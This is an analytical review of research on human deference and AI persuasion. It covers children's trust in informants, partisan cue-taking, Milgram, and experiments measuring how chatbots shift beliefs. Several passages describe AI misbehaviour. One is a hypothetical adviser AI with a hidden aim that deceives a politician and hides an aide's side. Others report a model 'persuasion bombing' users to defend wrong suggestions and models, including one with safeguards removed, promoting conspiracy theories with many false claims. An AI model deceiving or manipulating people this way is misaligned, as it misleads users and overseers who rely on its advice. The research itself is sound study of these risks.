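AI advisers may not always appear disinterested. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, warned that people who treat the models as assistants or companions might come to defer to them, and that advertising would make this more worrying. OpenAI reported in 2026 that, within six weeks, its trial of advertisements was bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. Users who notice the advertisements may become more suspicious, as readers of sponsored articles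 do, but they may be unable to tell whether an advertiser has influenced a particular answer.

### How many people consult chatbots

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. If one user in a thousand asked about a subject on which the system was biased, the biased answer would reach 1.2 million people in a week, compared with the twenty the fake doctor reached in a year.

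Many people ask chatbots about matters they can't easily check. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year, as many as had used social media. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the largest increases among first-time users and people aged 45 and over. It also found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care, who are presumably less able to ask a doctor whether the chatbot was right.

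*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Nearly everyone who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. This is weak evidence that the information was correct, since an explanation of a blood test can be clear and reassuring but wrong. Many users may therefore be crediting chatbots with a good record they have never properly checked.

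Officials have adopted AI too. According to the forum post, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The writer offers this as a reply to people who expect governments to adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them. But using a chatbot to summarise a bill differs greatly from letting it decide whom to dismiss. Heavy use also does not prove deep trust, since Americans remain sceptical of AI companies even as they consult chatbots more, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026).

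### Rival AIs, human critics and reasons to check

A competing AI might expose the lie. In the Bayes example, suppose the client asks a second, equally accurate adviser the same question, and this adviser has an independent 10% chance of a hidden aim. If it also affirms the claim, the probability that the claim is true rises from 48% to about 88%. If it denies the claim, and has no hidden reason to do so, the probability falls to about 2%. A second opinion is therefore very valuable if it is independent. If both advisers share a hidden aim, the second one's agreement adds nothing when they are acting on it.

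According to the post, rival AIs might not reliably help. They might cooperate with each other even if they had different goals, or never have a chance to see the lie. People who watch two AIs disagree might also trust their favourite, or dismiss the dispute as a typical AI mistake. The idea that rivals would cooperate is speculative, and the post leaves it open. The politician can also ask a rival about the aide instead of waiting for it to volunteer.

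People who know the truth, starting with the aide, could speak up. The writer replies that tobacco executives maintained for a long time that smoking was safe, despite many attempts to correct them. An AI that sorts the politician's mail and summarises documents could hide the aide's side or describe it unfairly. If the aide got a meeting anyway, the politician might treat the aide's defence as one argument against many. The tobacco example is not very convincing, because the executives profited from the false belief, whereas the politician would lose a loyal aide.

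A real case in the comments below the post gives some support to both sides. A British police force helped to keep Israeli fans away from a football match, partly because of a previous visit by their team that an AI had invented. The police had good reason to check this claim but didn't. Other people found the error, and the chief constable apologised. However, nobody was trying to hide the mistake, and football records are much easier to check than an aide's loyalty.

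People with a lot to lose also have an incentive to check for themselves. The writer replies that people who distrust very capable AIs will fall behind those who don't. This is a good reason not to check everything, but it matters less for rare and important decisions. For example, a politician who accepts 99 routine suggestions can still call the think tank before dismissing an aide.

Questioning an AI may be a poor way to check its advice. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG, in which a language model responded to challenges by arguing harder for its suggestions, even wrong ones. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". A user who takes a confident defence as evidence could end up more convinced of a mistake than before checking. Users would do better to consult a source that does not depend on the AI.

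One commenter on the post compared AIs to technical advisers, who often exaggerate threats in their field or have political biases. These advisers have considerable influence but have not destroyed democracies. The writer replied that a human adviser can rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians have so far done most of the important thinking themselves. An AI that filtered their information and did much of their reasoning would have far more influence.

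*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, another forum post, concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat at present, and calls for more research on the long-term influence of AI companions. The trusted-adviser argument could still be right, because it concerns more capable systems and relationships that last for months or years. Single-conversation experiments can't test it well, and researchers disagree about how far the results of such experiments apply to everyday life.

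The commenter eventually agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer on every question of strategy to the more capable AIs the writer had in mind. But the commenter objected to calling this persuasion, because the argument hardly depends on the AI being good at persuading. A politician who has stopped questioning an adviser will act on a false claim even if the adviser states it badly.

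## Whether deference to parents and leaders is blind or selective

If people believe what they hear by default, small children should be the most credulous, since they know little and have hardly any practice at doubting. But if people check what they hear, even young children should prefer some speakers to others and change their minds about a speaker who turns out to be wrong. Similar predictions apply to adults and the politicians they support. Researchers have tested both groups, mostly by having a trusted source contradict another speaker or what the person can plainly see.

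### Choosing between two speakers

Sperber and colleagues cite research in which 16-month-olds noticed when someone used a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds often tried to correct statements they thought were false. But a child can notice an error without trusting the speaker any less.

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two speakers, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. Both speakers then offered names for objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which speaker had been right or wrong trusted the accurate one, while the rest trusted both about equally. The children who trusted both may therefore have lost track of who had said what, rather than knowing which speaker was accurate and disregarding it.

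Pasquini and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers monitor the relative accuracy of informants*, showed children films of two people naming objects and varied how often each was right. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate person in every pairing, including someone who was right 75% of the time over someone who was right 25% of the time. Three-year-olds did so only if one of the two had made no mistakes. They seem to have distinguished only between people who had made a mistake and people who hadn't. This rule is crude because it groups someone who is wrong once with someone who is nearly always wrong, but children who use it are still paying attention to accuracy.

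Children also check what speakers say against what they have seen themselves. In two related experiments, most four-year-olds trusted a speaker who had been accurate before, but rejected even that speaker's claim when it contradicted something they had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective, but Sperber and colleagues report that most children that age stuck to what they saw when several of the experimenters' accomplices gave the same wrong answer.

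### A speaker who is wrong every time

In those experiments on accuracy, children who stopped trusting one speaker could turn to the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told* describes an experiment by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues in which three-year-olds had only one adult to rely on, and she always misled them. She hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups, then either told the child it was under the other cup or silently put an arrow on the other cup. Each child played eight times and could keep the sticker whenever they looked under the right cup.

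The children who saw the arrow soon learned to ignore it. Of the 16 who heard the adult speak, nine never found a sticker. A child who picked cups at random would miss all eight stickers only about once in 256 games, so these nine were following what she said. In a University of Virginia news release, Jaswal calls this bias toward believing what they are told a short cut that saves children from having to evaluate what people say. It works because parents and carers usually tell children what they believe to be true.

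The contrast with the arrow might not mean that children have a special trust in speech. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* suggests that a child misled by an arrow could still trust the adult but decide that the arrow means something else. "It's under the yellow one" is hard to reinterpret. In an earlier experiment by Couillard and Woodward, three-year-olds kept searching under an empty bowl over ten trials when an adult pointed to it, and did so more than when she put a marker on it. Pointing isn't speech, so familiar signals in general may have this effect on young children.

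Some three-year-olds may doubt an adult but be unable to act on that doubt. In a later experiment with 58 children aged two and a half to three and a half, an adult repeatedly contradicted what the children had just seen. Those who kept deferring to the adult did worse on a separate test of holding back an automatic response. Because adults are usually right, believing them may become a habit that small children find hard to override.

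Children may also agree with adults without believing them. In *The Quest for Truth*, 29% to 43% of the children who tested a surprising claim and found it false still endorsed it afterwards, depending on the experimenter. Many studies of children's trust measure only which answer a child endorses, so they probably overstate how much children believe adults. Politeness can't easily explain the sticker result, though, because the children lost a sticker each time they followed the adult.

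### A mother against a stranger

In *Young children's trust in their mother's claims* (2009), Corriveau, Harris and colleagues had 147 British children listen to their mother and a stranger disagree. At about four, the children saw unfamiliar objects, such as a toilet flapper, and heard each woman give a different made-up name or use for them. At about five, they saw computer-made pictures that mixed two things. Some were an even mix, such as half cow and half horse, so either woman could be right. Others were uneven, such as three-quarters bird and one-quarter fish, and the mother always gave the name that fitted the smaller part.

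Researchers had classified each child's attachment to the mother at 15 months by watching how the baby behaved when she left the room and came back. Secure babies use their mother as a base for exploring. Avoidant babies keep their distance from her, resistant babies stay close and explore little, and disorganised babies show signs of fear or confusion. The table shows how often children in each group accepted the mother's answer over the stranger's.

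| | Avoidant (26 children) | Secure (96) | Resistant (9) | Disorganised (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | 57% | 63% | 75% | 62% |
| Picture fits both names equally | 43% | 63% | 81% | 48% |
| Picture mostly fits the stranger's name | 48% | 40% | 53% | 48% |

Across all the children, these figures are about 63% for the unfamiliar objects, 59% for the evenly mixed pictures and 43% for the pictures that favoured the stranger. The children tended to side with their mother when they had no other evidence, and with the stranger when they could see that the stranger was probably right. Even so, 43% is high, because Jaswal had found that children of this age normally name such pictures by their main features. A mother calling a bird a fish evidently persuaded many of them, or at least got them to agree. The experiment did not include a pair of strangers for comparison, so some children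 might have accepted the odd name from any adult.

Corriveau and colleagues also counted which woman the children chose to ask. On the combined measure, avoidant children relied on their mother least and resistant children relied on her most, even after allowing for vocabulary and social class. The result for resistant children is based on only nine children. The pattern did not hold when the picture supported the stranger's answer, where avoidant children accepted their mother's answer slightly more often than secure children did. Attachment therefore seems to affect how much children turn to their mother in general, but this experiment gives little reason to think secure children are better than avoidant ones at spotting her mistakes.

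### What changes between three and five

Children, especially younger ones, may keep trusting a familiar person who has been wrong. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, gave 61 children aged three to five a choice between a teacher from their own preschool and one they had never met. At first, every age group preferred the familiar teacher. The children then watched one teacher name common objects correctly while the other made mistakes. When the familiar teacher made the mistakes, three-year-olds trusted her about as much as before. Older children trusted her less, and the change was clearest among the five-year-olds.

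Children take longer to learn about dishonesty than about mistakes. Three-year-olds already prefer kind speakers to unkind ones, according to Sperber and colleagues, but children begin to predict that a dishonest speaker will say false things at about age four. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that at around five, children start to distrust people who stand to gain from misleading them, such as an opponent in a game.

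Sperber and colleagues suggest that the change at four may happen because children are getting better at controlling their own responses. This would fit the finding that the most deferential small children had trouble holding back an automatic response. Psychologists once thought the change happened because younger children did not understand that people could have false beliefs. Sperber and colleagues find this less plausible now, because experiments that don't rely on language suggest that even one-year-olds expect people to act on false beliefs.

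Three-year-olds therefore give some support to the view that people believe what they are told by default, and five-year-olds give more support to the view that people check it. Neither age group fits either view completely, because three-year-olds can reject what an inaccurate stranger tells them, and five-year-olds will quite often call a bird a fish if their mother does.

### Copying an adult's useless actions

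Children get more selective about believing what they are told, but not about which actions they copy. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how a person got a reward out of a box, using some actions that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the useless actions were easy to spot, the chimpanzees left them out, but the children kept copying them, which psychologists call overimitation.

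Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried hard to stop children from copying useless actions. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such actions. An experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then ask which action had been necessary. The experimenter lavishly praised children who said the feather was "silly". The experimenter then used both useful and useless actions to get a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar puzzle box, told the children they could get it out however they wanted, and left the room.

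The children still tended to copy the useless actions. Another 62 children, who had the same training but never saw anyone open the puzzles, seldom operated the useless parts. The odds that a child would operate a useless part were 147 times higher on one puzzle, 22 times higher on another and five times higher on the third for children who had seen the puzzles opened than for those who had not. Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as the rest.

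To test whether the children were playing along with an adult's game, Lyons and colleagues told them the study was over and gave them a prize. The experimenter then pretended to be in a hurry and asked each child to check whether the turtles were back in the puzzles. On two of the three puzzles, copying did not fall by a statistically significant amount. On the third it fell, but the children still used the useless part four times as often as those who had never seen the adult use it.

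The experimenter also directly warned another 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. These children still copied about as often as those who had received no warning, though the group was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Lyons and colleagues conclude that children who watch an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object automatically take each action to be part of how the object works. Two findings support this. Children who copied a useless action often found an easier way to do it than the adult had, which suggests that they cared about results and not just about matching the adult. Children also mostly stopped copying the useless action when it was done on a separate object that did not touch the one holding the turtle, presumably because they could not see how it could matter. This result comes from only 29 children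 and was barely statistically significant.

Children's copying of useless actions does not decline between the ages of three and five. Lyons and colleagues found no difference by age, while Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2020) found that older preschoolers copied more useless actions than younger ones. Adults also copy them. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, researchers set up a transparent puzzle box at a zoo, where an accomplice posing as a visitor opened it using some useless actions and walked off. Most of the children and adults who tried it afterwards copied those actions, without knowing they were in an experiment. This fits the theory that people copy successful individuals wholesale. It fits less well with the theory that people are constantly vigilant, since everyone could see that the actions did nothing.

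### Supporters who follow their leader

Adults seldom need guidance from politicians on simple tasks, such as opening a box, but they do need someone to tell them whether a tariff is a good idea. Conservatives tend to hold the views of conservative politicians, either because they chose politicians who agreed with them or because they adopted the politicians' views. Ordinary surveys can't easily separate these two explanations.

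Donald Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, such as the minimum wage, at different times. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told some people about his liberal statements and others about his conservative ones, then asked what they thought of the policies. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump had taken. The most likely to follow him were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and self-described conservatives.

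The conservatives are the most surprising of these groups because they followed Trump even towards liberal policies. Barber and Pope infer that many of them are loyal to a group more than to a set of principles. People who know little about a policy could reasonably use a trusted politician's view to guess whether they would like it, but that is a weaker excuse for people who claim to have conservative principles and could have applied them.

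Partisans will follow a leader only so far. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, a later study of cues from Trump, found that Republicans resisted a liberal position more when they cared about the issue, as Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion would predict.

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz looked for the same thing outside experiments in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using panel surveys, in which the same people are interviewed several times. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market became a major issue. Afterwards, people's views on the plan matched their choice of candidate more closely. This could have happened because people who liked the plan switched to Bush, or because people who liked Bush came to support the plan. Panel surveys make it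 possible to tell which happened, because they record what each person thought before the issue became prominent. Lenz found little sign that people changed candidates to match their views, and much more evidence that they changed their views to match their candidate.

Lenz found the same pattern on other issues, though voters did seem to judge politicians on the state of the economy. The panels show that supporters moved towards their leader's position, but don't fully explain why. Someone who supported Bush in 2000 heard his arguments for the plan as well as his position on it, and may have found the arguments convincing.

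Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, separated the two influences. They surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden, on 24 issues. Before giving an opinion on an issue, people saw one of four things:

- their leader's position
- a message arguing against that position
- both
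- neither

*Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a summary from MIT, gives the example of waterboarding, which Trump supported. Some Trump voters read that, according to a Senate report, the CIA itself had concluded that such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

As an invented example, suppose that this message alone lowers support for waterboarding by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and learning Trump's position alone raises it by 0.4. People who see both should end up 0.4 points higher if loyalty makes them ignore the argument, but only about 0.1 points higher if they take account of both. Tappin and colleagues found the second pattern. Leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments had about as much effect on people who knew that their leader disagreed as on those who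 didn't. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and got the same results.

Tappin and colleagues think people follow leaders because a leader's position is useful information, not out of blind loyalty. Their result is evidence against loyalty that makes people ignore arguments. But the experiment would give the same results if voters moved towards Trump's position purely out of loyalty and were still open to the CIA's conclusion. In real politics, people also hear reasons for their leader's position and attacks on the other side's evidence, which this experiment left out.

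An experiment with speeches on immigration gives better support to the information account. Participants heard Barack Obama or Trump speak for or against immigrants, or heard an actor read the same words. Hearing the leader rather than the actor made a difference mainly when leaders told their own supporters something unexpected. If supporters simply obeyed their leader, hearing him should also have mattered when he said the usual things. An unexpected statement gives supporters more new information, and it can also lead them to a view they would not have reached by themselves.

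These changes of opinion can last for days. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt told American adults where the parties stood on five issues and questioned them again three days later. About half of the effect remained.

### Obeying an order without believing it

The most famous experiments on authority measured what people did, not what they believed. At Yale University in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited men for what he said was a study of memory and punishment. Each man was told to read out word pairs and give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the shock by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter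 told him to go on, using up to four set phrases that ranged from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

In the first published version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of the 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram then ran many variations and found that obedience depended heavily on the circumstances.

| Version | Gave the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room | 26 of 40 |
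| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Shabby office with no apparent link to Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Another participant, not the experimenter, suggested raising the shocks | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0 of 20 |

Many of the 26 men who gave the maximum shock in Milgram's experiment clearly did not believe that what they were doing was right. They sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter, and 14 of the 40 participants laughed nervously. Like a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor, they obeyed without being convinced. Their obedience therefore doesn't show that ordinary people will believe whatever an authority says, though it is often cited as proof.

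Belief did play some part. When participants worried about the learner, the experimenter said the shocks might be painful but caused "no permanent tissue damage". A man who trusted him had less reason to stop. Others may have suspected that nobody was being hurt. In Milgram's follow-up survey, only a little over half of the participants said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks. We therefore can't tell from the number who reached 450 volts how many men trusted the experimenter's word, how many realized the shocks were fake, and how many obeyed despite what they believed.

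Milgram thought that people who accept an authority stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that the men who continued did so because they identified with the experimenter and thought they were helping science. On this account, obedience fell when the learner was closer or the setting less scientific because the men identified less with the experimenter or more with the learner.

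Haslam and Reicher's best evidence that Milgram's participants continued because they shared the experiment's purpose, rather than because they were obeying orders, comes from the four phrases the experimenter used to urge them on. The second, "The experiment requires that you continue", appeals to a shared purpose, while the fourth, "You have no other choice", is an order. If people were obeying orders, the fourth should have worked best. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment decades later, nobody who heard it went on. Only the most reluctant people heard it, though, which could explain the result. So Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney gave people an unpleasant task, choosing hostile words to describe more and more likeable groups, and assigned each person just one of the phrases. Appeals to science kept them going longer than orders did. Choosing hostile words is much milder than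 electrocuting a stranger, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't settle why people continued in Milgram's experiment at Yale.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, Milgram's participants were more like party supporters than soldiers. People who think an experimenter or a president is working for a cause they share have a reason to go along, and may also be more willing to believe that person's claims. This deference is selective, but it depends on whether the speaker seems to be on their side, which is a poor guide to whether the speaker is right.

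### When a trusted source has no rival

Deference in these experiments was selective, since it varied with the source's accuracy, closeness and group, but it could persist despite clear evidence against the source. Whether anyone offers an alternative may make a difference. Some three-year-olds abandoned an inaccurate speaker when they could turn to an accurate one, while nine of the 16 who heard the woman with the stickers followed her to the wrong cup eight times in a row. Most of Milgram's participants continued to the end when they were alone with the experimenter, but most stopped when two others refused. Trump's voters moved away from his position when someone gave them a reason to.

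This comparison is loose, because the experiments differ in many other ways, and three-year-olds who could choose between two teachers kept relying on the familiar one even after she had made mistakes. But the comparison fits Mercier's view that censorship has worked better than persuasion in Russia.

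## Whether chatbots persuade by argument or by trust in the source

Tappin and colleagues could compare the effects of Trump's position and an argument against it because they could show people one without the other. A chatbot usually gives reasons for a claim and seems like a knowledgeable source at the same time. If people are persuaded only by the reasons, seeming like an expert won't help a chatbot with a weak case. But if they are persuaded partly by trust in the chatbot, it can mislead them more easily.

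Some researchers have tested this by changing what the chatbot says. Others have kept the words the same and changed the source label, which is what people are told about who or what wrote them.

### Debunking conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had been too shallow and too general, whereas an influential view held that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. Committed believers often know a great deal of evidence for their theory, much of it wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who knows less. Believers in the same theory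 may also rely on different evidence, and a chatbot can respond to whatever each of them brings up.

*Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of these conversations. The chatbot still reduced belief when people knew it was trying to change their minds, when they were told to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It had no detectable effect in only one version, where the researchers told it to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

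That chatbot was presumably as fluent and patient as the others, so those qualities were not enough to change these people's minds. This is evidence against the strongest form of Maynard's hypothesis, at least for beliefs that people already hold firmly. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach, but their explanations are weaker evidence because people may prefer to think that facts convinced them.

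### Packing a conversation with facts

Much larger experiments on politics also suggest that facts matter. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. The plainest, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people 8.3 points on average compared with a control group. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points. Two well-studied techniques did worse than the plain instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences.

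Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across everything they tested, and 75% among models that had only their developers' own training.

Mercier had expected chatbots to gain from tailoring arguments to each person and answering objections. Giving the model information about the person, such as age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points. Conversation made more difference, as talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

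The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to be the least accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

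The inaccurate claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it did not become more persuasive, but the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

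### Debaters against an AI at human speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report 18,978 conversations in which people typed messages to either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for a second attempt, after spending eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

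| Persuader | Average change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI with no such limits | about 13 |

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference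 in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

The limits changed several things at once, including how long people waited and how much they had to read, but two findings suggest that information mattered most. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The limits also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only half as much.

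The experiment can't entirely rule out trust in AI as an explanation. Nobody told participants they were talking to an AI, but anyone who received 294 words in under a second might have guessed, and people did rate the slower AI as more human.

In a separate experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, or to a canvasser whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. But participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, including questions about emotion, so it is hard to tell from the ratings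 which technique worked. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Changing the label on the same words

Early experiments on source labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people liked vaccine messages less when they thought an AI rather than a health agency had written them. In another, people rated identical arguments as less persuasive under an AI label. In a third, the AI label made the source seem less competent but did not affect whether people intended to use its advice. How people rate a message is a poor measure of whether it changed their minds.

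In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase was almost exactly the same with the AI label as with no label. Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

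The true disadvantage of the AI label compared with the human one could still be as large as 2.9 points, nearly a third of the average effect. Both labels also described an expert, so the result may mean that people ignored the source or trusted an expert AI about as much as an expert human. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman avoided this problem in their examination study by comparing a national commission with a high school class as sources. The group with no label is more informative, since its members changed their minds just as much without hearing about any expert.

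Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar test with full conversations. In their study, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a chatbot that argued against it. The researchers varied whether they described the chatbot as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it wrote in a human, conversational style. The conversations reduced belief, and neither the description nor the style made a significant difference.

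*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* (2026) reports a study of 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 12.9 points out of 100 among people who thought the chatbot was human and by 7.1 points among those who knew it was an AI. In a control group, it rose by 0.8 points. The difference of 5.9 points between the two chatbot groups could plausibly be from 2.6 to 9.2.

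People in this study thought the supposed human was more neutral than the AI, and this statistically accounted for most of the difference. That seems to conflict with Maynard's suggestion that chatbots gain trust by appearing to have no stake in the matter. But the finding is correlational, and people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to call whoever had persuaded them neutral.

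The wording may also have contributed. To make messages sound human, the researchers used a second prompt that called for less information, no compliments and a few grammatical mistakes. If only the people who thought they were talking to a human received these messages, the style could explain some of the gap. Boissin and colleagues found that style made no significant difference, which makes this less likely. The subject may have mattered too. Someone who thinks the authorities lied about the pandemic may well suspect that they also control what a chatbot says about it.

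### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which the AI label had the opposite effect. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they thought was either a chatbot or another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

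In pilot studies, people said that an AI was hard to persuade because it had no real opinions or because its position was fixed in advance, so there was little point in arguing with it. They did not seem to think that the AI knew better. The label therefore changed how much people defended their own view, rather than making them trust the source more. This may matter less for conspiracy theories, because believers have more reason to defend a theory they care about than people have to defend a preference for exercising in the morning.

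Labels can also affect how carefully people read. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one, the commenter argued that people in Nepal should stick with tradition because fear of snakes had long kept them alive. On a five-point scale, people gave the faulty comments an average of 3.35 if they thought a human had written them, 2.53 if they thought an AI had, and 2.40 if they knew nothing about the author. Comments supposedly written by a human with AI help were rated as highly as those supposedly written by a human alone. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label.

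The human label seems to have made people less careful. Those who saw it, with or without a mention of AI help, finished about three minutes sooner than the rest, who took about 28 minutes. People who saw the AI label were about as critical as those who saw no label. In Tomaino's experiments, by contrast, people facing an AI put up less resistance. But those participants had their own opinion to defend, while Nahar and colleagues asked people to look for faults in someone else's reasoning, after a short introduction to fallacies.

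Nahar and colleagues' result may help explain why labels made so little difference in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where the messages were evidence-based and the researchers had corrected any factual errors. If labels matter mainly when the reasoning is bad, an experiment that uses only good messages will underestimate how much a trusted label could help a dishonest speaker.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

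If people evaluated a chatbot's reasons well, it should be easier to talk them out of a false belief than into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers let the models lie, except in one study where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0 to 100 scale, and how many of the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

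| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

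Except for the version told to be accurate, the models promoted the theories about as effectively as they debunked them, even though about nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first study, participants thought the model that promoted the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one that debunked it, and was no more biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among participants the AI had persuaded of the theory.

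Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by almost two-thirds and hardly affected debunking. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory once it had begun listing accurate facts. When it followed its instructions, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect of the standard version. It could do this with mostly true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so checking each claim would not protect a listener.

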